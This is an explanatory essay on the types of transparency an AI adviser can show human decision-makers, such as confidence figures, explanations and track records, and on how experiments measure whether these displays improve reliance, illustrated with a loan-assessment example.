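# Types of Transparency in AI Advice and Their Effects on Human Decisions

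## What an AI adviser can show, and how the types are sorted

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends an answer or an action to a person who makes the final decision. Lenders use such systems to assess loan applications, doctors use them to read scans, and military operators use them to choose routes for unmanned vehicles. The system almost always gives its recommendation first, and the person then follows it or decides otherwise. Transparency is the information about the adviser or its advice that the person sees in addition to the recommendation. Designers hope that adding it will lead to appropriate reliance, which means that the person follows the advice when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

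A lender reviewing an application for a three-year loan might see only "will not repay" on the AI adviser's screen. The lender cannot tell whether this prediction is nearly certain or a close call, or whether it rests on a sound reason or a clerical error in the file. The system could also show its confidence in the prediction, such as 69%, the documents it used, the facts that counted most against the applicant, or how often its earlier predictions came true. These additions give the lender different information, and researchers have classified them in conflicting ways.

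### Transparency towards the user

The word "transparency" has several other uses in writing about AI. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, lists organizational, process, data, algorithmic and decision transparency before it narrows the subject to what a person needs to oversee and work with a system. Public disclosure falls outside that narrower subject. A developer may publish a document about a model's training data, test results and known weaknesses, and regulators or journalists may learn a lot from it, but it contains nothing about the applicant a lender is assessing. Research on the computations inside a neural network is different from both, and its findings may never reach a lender's screen.

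Other authors use "transparency" for a technical property of the model. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), following Lipton's (2018) taxonomy, calls a model simulatable if a user can mentally follow each step from input to output, decomposable if every component makes intuitive sense, and algorithmically transparent if people can understand the procedure that trained it. A model can have all three properties without giving the lender any information beyond its verdict. For example, a bank might run a list of ten plain rules on its server and send the branch only the result. Conversely, a neural network that nobody can follow step by step may come with a confidence figure and a careful record of its past errors.

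### Levels borrowed from situation awareness

The best-known scheme for transparency towards the user came out of military research on robots and planning software. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a technical report of the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) treated transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". In this literature, an agent is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence.

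They called their scheme the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model and took its structure from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. In a passage that the National Academies quote, Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates these three levels with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together (perception), works out what their grouping and position suggest about their objective (comprehension), and judges how likely they are to attack (projection).

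Chen and colleagues applied the same division to information about an agent. Level 1 covers its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about these predictions. For the loan adviser, level 1 might be "assessing repayment over 36 months", level 2 might be the applicant's heavy debts, and level 3 might be the expected course of the loan if the lender grants it.

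Level 2 information can be shown graphically as well as in words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map display in which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment fits the task. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the closest vehicle can quickly see from the icon's opacity that the vehicle lacks the necessary equipment.

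The word "level" is misleading for transparency because it suggests that each level depends on the one before. Endsley's levels do, since a person projects the future from what he or she has perceived and understood. But Chen and colleagues wrote that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning between them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later update of the scheme, describes the three levels as independent. They are better read as kinds of content than as amounts, although many experiments have added each level to the previous ones.

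### What a robot should convey

In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), published a year before the SAT model, Lyons objected that researchers had largely limited transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. He proposed four "robot-to-human" models, each a body of knowledge the system should convey to its user. He uses "robot" to mean any autonomous system that must operate under uncertainty.

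The intentional model conveys the system's purpose and the general principles it follows, including whether it may ever override a human instruction. The task model conveys the system's current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. Lyons describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will wait, but one who thinks it should be returning to base will suspect a fault. The analytical model conveys how the system reaches decisions. An operator who knows that the system combines satellite images with data from ground sensors can take over on learning that somebody has tampered with the sensors. The environment model conveys terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

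Lyons added two "robot-of-human" models, which cover the system's information about how it divides the work with its user and whether the user is overloaded or tired. These models matter for a car that monitors a drowsy driver, but hardly at all for an AI loan adviser. The intentional model does apply to loan advice, because a lender should read "will not repay" differently if the bank built the system to flag every doubtful file for a second look than if it built it to make its best guess on each one.

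*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* names Lyons's models and the SAT model as the two main theoretical models of transparency. Both describe what an operator should know about the machine.

### Lists of users' questions

Another line of work starts from the person. Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected the questions that people asked about "context-aware" applications, programs that act on what sensors detect, and sorted them into what they called intelligibility types. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, restated the types for machine learning in general. Put to the loan adviser, the main questions would run as follows:

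- **Inputs:** what information about this applicant did the system use?
- **What Output, and What Else:** what did it predict, and what else could it have predicted, such as "will repay late"?
- **Certainty:** how certain is the prediction?
- **Why:** which facts led to "will not repay"?
- **Why Not:** why did the system not predict "will repay"?
- **How To:** what would have to be different for it to predict "will repay"?
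- **What If:** what would it predict if the applicant asked for half the amount?

They also added a When type, which points to example cases in which a given outcome occurs. The differences between Why, Why Not and How To matter more than they may seem to. Lim and colleagues argue that people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, so a lender who asks "why?" usually has another outcome in mind and wants to know why it didn't happen. An answer that only lists each fact's weight does little to show what would have changed the result.

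Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a similar list, an "XAI (explainable AI) question bank", and discussed it in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. Six of its nine types of question concern the model's logic: How, Why, Why not, What if, How to be that, and How to still be this, which asks how much could change without altering the prediction. The other three concern the training data, the output and the system's performance. A designer of a supply-chain tool said that users had to know why the system expected a delivery to be late, because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call.

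Lim and colleagues' list has a type for certainty but none for how often the system has been right. Liao and colleagues cover that under performance, but they have no type for certainty about a single prediction.

### Where confidence belongs

These schemes treat confidence less consistently than any other item. Chen and colleagues put it at SAT level 3, as uncertainty about projections. That suits the loan adviser, since "will not repay" is a statement about the future. It works much less well for an adviser that labels a shadow on a scan as a tumour, because the label is about the present and the doctor's first question is how likely it is to be right.

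The National Academies draw on a model by Endsley and Jones that identifies four sources of uncertainty. In the lender's case, the stated income may be unverified (data). The system may have put the applicant in the wrong risk group (comprehension). Events over the next three years may make the forecast wrong (projection). Even if the forecast is right, refusing the loan may not be the best decision (decision). A single figure of 69% does not show how many of these sources it accounts for. If the system assumed the stated income was correct, the 69% does not include the uncertainty about income.

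Lim and colleagues instead group certainty with inputs and outputs, as part of the state of the system, and keep it separate from the Why and How To questions about inference. In SAT terms, that would put certainty closer to level 1 than to level 3.

Even researchers who work with the SAT model have not kept confidence at level 3 in practice. The 2018 update states that level 3 includes uncertainty, but it describes an experiment that treated uncertainty as a separate, fourth item. In that experiment, which used a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers, participants saw four displays: level 1, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three levels plus uncertainty. Bhaskara compared five experiments, not all of them built on the SAT model, and found the same inconsistency among them. The display that she classes as "high transparency" added predicted outcomes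 in three experiments, uncertainty in another, and only the time at which the agent had received a report in the remaining one. A finding that "high transparency" did or did not help therefore means little unless the reader knows what was on the screen.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, went furthest by treating confidence as separate from transparency. They varied the two independently, so that at both low and high transparency some participants saw the system's confidence and others did not. Whether confidence counts as a kind of transparency is a question of terminology, but they were right to vary it separately. A designer can show a confidence figure or a projected outcome without the other, and only a separate comparison can show which one had an effect.

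Researchers also classify past performance inconsistently. Chen and colleagues list "history of past performance" under both level 2 and level 3. Lyons's task model includes reliability under particular conditions, along with goals and progress. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of robots that share control with a person, restates level 3 as probabilities of success or failure based on the history of performance, combining confidence with past performance.

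### Four types

A division into four types avoids most of these overlaps. Action information is what the system did, is doing or plans to do: its goal, inputs, steps and expected outcomes. An explanation is information about why the system gave this recommendation. Confidence is the system's stated probability, category or phrase for how likely this particular recommendation is to be right. Track-record information is how often the system has been right, overall or on cases like the present one. The older schemes map onto the four types roughly like this:

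| Scheme | Action information | Explanation | Confidence | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT model | Level 1, and projected outcomes from level 3 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 2 and 3 |
| Robot-to-human models | Intentional, task and environment models | Analytical model | No separate place | Task model |
| Intelligibility types | Inputs, What Output, What Else | Why, Why Not, How To, What If, When | Certainty | None |
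| XAI question bank | Input (training data), Output | How, Why, Why not, What if, How to be that, How to still be this | None | Performance |

Suppose that the loan applicant is self-employed. Under each type, the lender might see something like the following beside "will not repay":

| Type | On the lender's screen |
|---|---|
| Action information | Predicting repayment over 36 months. Used: application form, credit file, bank statements. Not used: tax return (missing). Expected if granted: payments stop in year two. |
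| Explanation | Against: debt payments take 45% of income; two missed payments last year. In favour: eight years in the same trade. |
| Confidence | 69% confident in this prediction. |
| Track record | Correct on 78% of 1,000 past loans, and on 62% of those to self-employed applicants. |

Action information lets the lender check whether the system worked on the right problem with the right data. The missing tax return, for example, may be the best evidence of a self-employed applicant's income, and the lender could not tell from the reasons or the 69% that the system never had it.

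An explanation lets the lender check the reasons for the prediction against facts the system lacks. If the applicant has documented that the two missed payments resulted from a bank's error, one of the main reasons for the prediction no longer holds. The 2018 update of the SAT model gives a similar military example, in which an agent plans around three constraints and an operator who has seen new intelligence reports tells it to ignore one. Without the agent's reasoning, the operator might not have noticed that the plan relied on a constraint that no longer mattered.

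The National Academies distinguish these two types partly by time. Display transparency, as they call it, gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability provides the logic behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. The committee expected that in fast-moving operations, explanations would mostly improve a person's understanding of the system for later occasions. When there is time to read them, as there usually is with a loan file, explanations can inform the current decision.

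Confidence lets the lender weigh the stakes, which reasons cannot do. Suppose the lender earns $1,500 if the applicant repays the loan and loses $6,000 if not. Granting the loan then breaks even when the chance of non-repayment is 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 6,000), or 20%. At 69%, the expected result of granting it is 0.31 × $1,500 − 0.69 × $6,000, a loss of $3,675. A recommendation without a confidence level can mislead, because granting the loan can lose money on average even when the applicant is likely to repay. If the adviser had predicted "will repay" with 69% confidence, the chance of non-repayment would still be 31%, which is above the break-even point. This reasoning depends on calibration, meaning that predictions made with 69% confidence come true about 69% of the time.

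Track-record information is the only one of the four types that requires past cases with checked outcomes, so it gives the lender a basis for deciding how much weight the adviser deserves. A new system can list its inputs, give reasons and state a confidence on its first day, but all of that information may be worthless. In lending, the track record covers only approved loans, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

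### One case or the whole system

The four types also differ in how much they cover. Computer scientists call an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of the entire model global, and Liao and colleagues use that distinction to sort methods of explanation. "Debt payments take 45% of this applicant's income" is a local explanation, while "The model gives most weight to debt relative to income" is a global one. About two thirds of the products in their study described their data or algorithm in general terms, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions. Users of many of those products could therefore learn how the system worked but not why it had reached a particular result.

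Action information divides in the same way, into the documents the system used for this file and the bank's purpose in building it. Confidence, as defined above, always concerns a single recommendation, while a track record covers many, though a designer can limit it to cases similar to the present one.

People easily confuse an AI's track record with its confidence, since both usually appear as percentages. A designer told Liao and colleagues about a system that had high precision, a measure of track record, but reported 67% confidence. The designer called the confidence figure "a stupid and hard to use metric". Such a system may be working properly, since one that is right in most cases can still have low confidence in a hard case.

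Lim and colleagues point out that people reason with the likelihood of an outcome in general, with the certainty for the case at hand, and with an intermediate figure for cases that share some feature, such as the risk of a disease among all men when the patient is a man. The general likelihood doesn't measure how often the adviser has been right. If 8% of all borrowers fail to repay, for example, that is useful to know, but it is a fact about borrowers.

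The lender's screen shows a figure for each scope: 78% accuracy on all past loans, 62% accuracy on loans to self-employed applicants, and 69% confidence in this prediction. These figures are consistent, because the 62% is an average over easy and difficult files, and this file may be easier than most. The 62% would be a reason to doubt the 69% if the adviser had typically stated a confidence of, say, 80% on those self-employed applicants, because it would then have been much too confident about people like this one.

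## How to tell whether a display helps

A bank that wants to add reasons or a confidence figure to its AI adviser's screen needs to know whether loan officers will decide better than they do with the recommendation alone. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between errors from following bad advice and errors from rejecting good advice, so it can stay the same when a display reduces one kind and increases the other.

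### Two displays with equal accuracy

Suppose an AI adviser chooses between two options and is right on 75 of 100 cases. With display A, people accept 90% of its correct recommendations and reject 30% of its wrong ones. With display B, they accept 80% of the correct recommendations and reject 60% of the wrong ones. When there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so the rejection rate for wrong advice equals error recovery. (With three or more options, a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so error recovery may be lower.) Accuracy then depends on three numbers:

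accuracy = AI's accuracy × acceptance of correct advice + AI's error rate × error recovery

For display A this gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75, and for display B it gives 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. The averages per 100 cases are:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (right answer) | 67.5 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected (right answer) | 7.5 | 15 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 17.5 | 10 |
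| Correct advice rejected (underreliance) | 7.5 | 15 |

The choice between displays A and B matters when one kind of error costs more than the other. For a lender who earns $1,500 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a bad one, making a bad loan costs more than refusing a good one. If the adviser recommends granting all 100 loans, following wrong advice means making a bad loan, while rejecting correct advice only forgoes a profit. With display A, lenders make 67.5 good loans and 17.5 bad ones, and lose $3,750 overall. With display B, they make 60 good loans and 10 bad ones, and earn $30,000. If the adviser instead recommends refusing all 100, rejecting correct advice means making a bad loan, and following wrong advice only forgoes a profit. Display A is then better, because lenders lose $33,750 with A and $67,500 with B.

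Which display is better also depends on how accurate the AI is. If people accepted correct advice and recovered from errors at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their decisions would be 84% accurate with A and 78% with B. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, they would be 66% accurate with A and 72% with B. A bank therefore can't choose a display from an experiment that reports only accuracy if its own AI is more or less accurate than the one tested. If the experiment reports acceptance of correct advice and error recovery separately, the bank can at least roughly estimate how each display would perform with its own AI.

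### Sensitivity and bias

Display B's users are better at telling good advice from bad, while display A's users are more inclined to accept whatever the AI recommends. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives each of these a number. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advisers by treating correct advice as the signal. The hit rate H is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then:

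d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25. For display A, H is 90% and F is 70%, so d′ is 0.76 and c is −0.90. For display B, H is 80% and F is 40%, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. A d′ of zero means people accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

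Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z-score, and they are common when a participant sees only a few wrong recommendations. Researchers usually correct for this by adding 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total. Someone who followed all five wrong recommendations then gets a false alarm rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

These measures can show that a gain in accuracy did not come from better judgement of the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher when the AI explained its advice in words, and counts this as an improvement in appropriate reliance. Yet participants corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and explanations did not measurably help them tell correct advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than not, a display can raise accuracy just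 by making people agree with the AI more often.

That isn't necessarily a bad thing, since people may have been too sceptical before. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill at using AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. Restated for accepting advice, it is:

β = (AI's error rate ÷ AI's accuracy) × (stakes when advice is wrong ÷ stakes when advice is correct)

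The stakes are the difference in payoff between handling the advice well and handling it badly. A person should accept the advice when the evidence in a case is at least β times as likely if the advice is correct as if it is wrong. If the stakes are the same for correct and wrong advice and the AI is right 75% of the time, β is one third, so people should accept even when the evidence leans somewhat against the advice. In the standard model the best bias is ln(β)/d′, which is −1.45 for display A and −1.00 for display B. Both groups are too sceptical by this standard. If they adopted the best bias without getting better at judging advice, accuracy would rise to 76.0% with A and 78.6% with B. If the stakes were three times as high when the advice is wrong as when it is correct, β would be 1 and the best bias zero. Both groups would then be too trusting, A's users far more so.

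### What people would have answered anyway

So far, "accepting" advice has meant giving the same answer as the AI. A person who never looks at the advice will still often agree with it, because both are often right. Someone who ignores the AI and is 80% accurate, both when it is right and when it is wrong, "accepts" 80% of its correct advice and "rejects" 80% of its wrong advice. This gives a d′ of 1.68, well above the d′ for either display.

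For this reason, Berger and colleagues calculate both rates only from cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. So people who agree with an AI in most cases may still be reluctant to change their minds when they disagree with it. A d′ or c calculated from all cases can't be compared with one calculated from disagreements alone.

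Researchers haven't settled on either approach. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with behavioural measures of reliance. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and used two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. In a two-option task, these are the same as H and 1 − F among disagreements. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether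 the AI's influence helped or harmed.

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure divided by how far their first estimate was from it. A lender who puts the risk of default at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. This measures only how much the advice influenced the person, and a high weight is a failure when the advice is bad.

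### Better than whom?

A person's accuracy with an AI means little without something to compare it to. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two comparisons:

augmentation = performance of person with AI − performance of person alone

synergy = performance of person with AI − performance of person alone or AI alone, whichever is better

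The results of an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks show the difference between augmentation and synergy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Augmentation was 14 percentage points but synergy was −4, so people would have done better to accept every recommendation. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, a gain of 9 points by both measures.

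Synergy is the right test when the bank could let the AI decide alone. When the law or the bank's own rules require a human decision, augmentation may be enough. Vaccaro and colleagues pool studies that measure performance in different units by converting each difference into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effects of working with generative AI, but only 171 came with a test of the AI alone, so synergy is unknown for most of the effects.

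Neither measure isolates the effect of a display. If lenders with recommendations and explanations beat lenders with no AI, the recommendations alone may account for the improvement. Measuring the effect of the explanations requires comparing people who see both with people who see only the recommendations. A complete experiment therefore has at least three groups: one with no AI, one with the recommendation only, and one with the recommendation and the display. It also needs a score for the AI alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used these three groups. In a study of fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan also gave some participants a heatmap with randomly highlighted words. If a random heatmap changes behaviour as much as a real one, people are responding to the presence of a heatmap rather than to which words it highlights.

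### What an ideal user could earn

Even in a study with every control group in place, a score of 77% could be close to the best people could do with a display or far below it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people's performance with that of an ideal user. This user sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given all of that, and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff.

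Their framework uses four quantities. The baseline is the payoff from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better. The benchmark is the ideal user's payoff, and the gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining person and AI could add. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the AI. Finally, the constrained benchmark is what an ideal user would earn if forced to have the same reliance level as the real one, but free to choose the cases. Two losses follow, each as a share of the gap:

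reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ gap

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual payoff) ÷ gap

In an invented example, a person and an AI each get 75 of 100 two-option cases right. They agree on 60 cases, of which 55 are right, and disagree on 40. The AI has a 75% chance of being right in each of the 20 disagreements that involve a familiar type of case, and a 25% chance in each of the other 20.

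- **Baseline:** 75 right, from always following either one.
- **Benchmark:** the ideal user follows the AI in the familiar 20 and the person in the other 20. That gives 15 + 15 right answers, plus the 55, or 85. The gap is 10.
- **Constrained benchmark:** the real user follows the AI in 30 disagreements, which is 10 too many. An ideal user who had to do the same would choose all 20 familiar cases and 10 of the others, and would get 80 right.
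- **Actual payoff:** the real user follows the AI in 17 familiar cases and 13 others, and on average gets 77 right.

The reliance loss is (85 − 80) ÷ 10, or 50%, and the discrimination loss is (80 − 77) ÷ 10, or 30%. The user captured the remaining 20% of the possible gain. The bank should mainly get this user to follow the AI less often. If the discrimination loss had been larger, general warnings would have done little, and the bank would have needed a display that marks the unfamiliar cases.

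This split changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations did not improve people's results with an AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the part of the study that used questions from a law-school admission test. They found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this worsened their results very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study, by contrast, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were barely better than chance. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so hardly any display could have produced synergy.

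The benchmark is harder to calculate than the example suggests, because every hotel review is different and no dataset shows how often an AI is right on reviews exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues' main analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the ideal user knows the observed outcomes. This sets the benchmark too high and may count bad luck as a failure to discriminate. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which if anything sets the benchmark too low, and reached the same conclusions. Even so, the size of a discrimination loss is less certain than its rank among the causes.

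The ideal user also gains nothing from an explanation that only restates how the AI got from the case to its answer, because they already know how much to rely on that answer. Such an explanation can help only real people, by bringing them closer to the benchmark. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes what an explanation could contribute in theory, what it could add to the information already in people's own judgements, and how much it actually changes their accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, calculate the second quantity as the ideal user's payoff with both the person's decisions and the new information, minus the payoff with the person's decisions alone. A designer can estimate it from past decisions before building anything. If it is close to zero, the new information can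 add little to what people already use.

### Why ratings of trust or understanding are not enough

Asking people whether they trust an adviser is much easier than calculating any of this. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also collected ratings, most often of people's confidence in their decisions or their trust in the system. The reviewers conclude that such ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. One person may report high trust in a system simply because its advice tends to match their own views, and another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

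Trust ratings also match appropriate reliance poorly, because a trust rating is typically one number for the whole system, whereas appropriate reliance depends on treating one recommendation differently from the next. If a display makes lenders trust all recommendations more, they will give higher ratings and accept more advice, both correct and wrong. At best, a trust rating tracks bias, and it contains almost no information about sensitivity. Ratings of understanding have a similar problem. A lender can understand that the adviser gave most weight to debt without being able to tell whether it was right to do so for this applicant.

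The displays people value can also differ from the ones that change their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a tool that advises on nurses' shift plans. Participants valued the explanations, and four linked them to being more willing to act on the advice. However, the explanations did not significantly change how many recommendations participants accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye-tracking showed, as ratings of usefulness could not, that participants spent more time on the explanation and less on the shift plan itself. This suggests that reading the reasons partly replaced checking the advice.

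Ratings are evidence of whether staff will be willing to use the tool, which a bank may care about, but they are not evidence of better lending.

### Before or after the advice

To count how often people change their minds, a researcher must know what they thought before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore asked for an answer, showed the advice, and let participants revise. Four showed the advice together with the case (the concurrent arrangement), and some studies used both.

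The drawback is that most real advisers give their recommendation immediately. A lender who has already written down "will repay" has examined the file and may be reluctant to change the prediction, while one who sees "will not repay" first may look only for reasons to agree. Results from one arrangement may therefore not hold in the other. Fogliato and colleagues tested both in a study of re-arrest predictions and found no clear difference in accuracy, but the study covered only one task and used lay participants.

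Researchers can avoid the choice by having the same people judge each case twice, some time apart. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, endoscopists diagnosed 504 videos of lesions without diagnostic advice and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same videos with it. Researchers can also compare separate groups. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI on a case, but only 25% of people with advice do, then the advice reduced disagreement by 15 percentage points out of 40, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. This comparison measures the average effect but can't show which individuals changed their minds.

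### Choosing the cases

Researchers often set the AI's accuracy by choosing which cases to show. Bansal and colleagues picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which their AI was about as accurate as people were. When an AI is far better than its users, accepting its advice is nearly always the best policy, so researchers can learn little about the users' judgement. Also, if the AI is right on 95% of cases, a participant who is shown 20 will see about one error, which is too few to measure error recovery.

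Selecting test cases to include more of the AI's errors can make its displayed confidence too high. Suppose an AI is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions, and 90 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher keeps all 10 wrong predictions but only 30 of the right ones, the AI is right on 75% of the remaining cases but still displays 90%. Participants who trust the figure will do worse than they would with the real system, so the experiment will make confidence displays look less useful than they are. The same problem can affect a track record. According to Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, researchers commonly make the mistake of telling participants how accurate the AI was in earlier tests and then showing them cases on which its accuracy is different.

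### Pay

Most participants in these experiments are online workers who will never meet the applicants or patients they make decisions about. Their main reward is money, and if the fee is fixed, the quickest way to earn it is to accept every recommendation without reading the display. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on decisions with AI that used such workers. Of the 88 that described the pay, 47 reported a base payment and a bonus, while 41 mentioned only a base payment. Researchers seldom explained how they chose the amount.

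A bonus helps only if it rewards what the researchers later measure. If they pay 50 cents for each right answer, users of displays A and B earn the same. Researchers who then fault display A's users for overreliance are applying a standard those users were never asked to meet. Hullman and colleagues found that only 7 of the 39 studies they assessed clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers, and 14 paid a flat rate.

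### Is there a right answer?

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. A person who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. Researchers should compare the decision with the best choice given the forecast and how bad it would be to get wet or to carry an umbrella, and the participant has to know both. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about failings in people's decisions, only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

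Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how common delays are. Suppose 10 of 100 flights are late, and the AI predicts a delay for 20 flights, of which 5 are late. It is right about those 5 flights and about 75 of the other 80, so it is 80% accurate, but 15 of its 20 warnings are false. Booking a flight despite a warning is therefore a good bet. Heeding the warning because the AI is 80% accurate is also reasonable given what the researchers disclosed, so neither choice shows a bias.

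When participants do have the necessary information, researchers can look for the step at which they went wrong. Hullman and colleagues list four kinds of error. The lender may start with a wrong idea of how many applicants default (prior loss), misread the 69% on the screen (receiver loss), give it too little weight (updating loss), or correctly conclude that the risk is above the 20% break-even point and grant the loan anyway (optimization loss). A clearer chart would help only with the misreading.

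Hullman and colleagues point out that a properly randomized experiment can still show that people decide more accurately with one display than with another, even if nobody told them the base rates or how serious each kind of error was. But such an experiment can't support the claim that people were irrational or "over-relied". One fair objection is that loan officers and doctors have knowledge that no instruction sheet contains. To account for this, Hullman and colleagues propose recording each person's own prediction before showing the advice and treating it as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues' benchmark does.

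### How many people

A well-designed experiment can still be too small to detect the effect of a display. Researchers express that effect as a standardized difference, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among participants. (It has nothing to do with d′.) For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

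n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

To reliably detect a standardized difference of 0.09, an experiment needs about 1,900 people per group, or nearly 3,900 to compare two displays. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that difference is 0.9 percentage points, which could still matter to a bank that makes a million decisions a year. With 20 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only a standardized difference of about 0.9 or larger, which is 9 percentage points in this example.

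Few studies come near the larger number. Those in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average. Split between two displays, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.32, and many studies compare more than two. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* used a sample size calculation to plan for 50 people per condition, which by the same formula is enough to detect a difference of about 0.56. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no sample size calculation.

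An experiment with only 20 people per group can find no significant difference even when the display has a useful effect. A significant result at that size requires an observed difference of at least 0.64 standard deviations, so if the true effect is 0.09, any significant finding in the display's favour exaggerates the effect at least sevenfold.

Letting each participant use both displays removes much of the variation between people. If a person's scores with the two displays correlate at 0.5, about 970 participants in total are enough to detect a difference of 0.09. But what people learn from one display may affect how they use the other, so researchers have to vary the order. Showing each person more cases also helps, particularly for measuring error recovery, which depends only on the cases the AI gets wrong. A participant who sees 20 cases from an AI with 75% accuracy gets only five wrong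 recommendations, so one lucky guess raises their error recovery by 20 percentage points.

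## Showing what the system did and what it expects to happen

The simplest display for an AI adviser shows only its answer. Action information is the most basic addition, because a designer can list the system's goal, inputs, steps, plan and expected outcomes without justifying any of them.

### The answer alone

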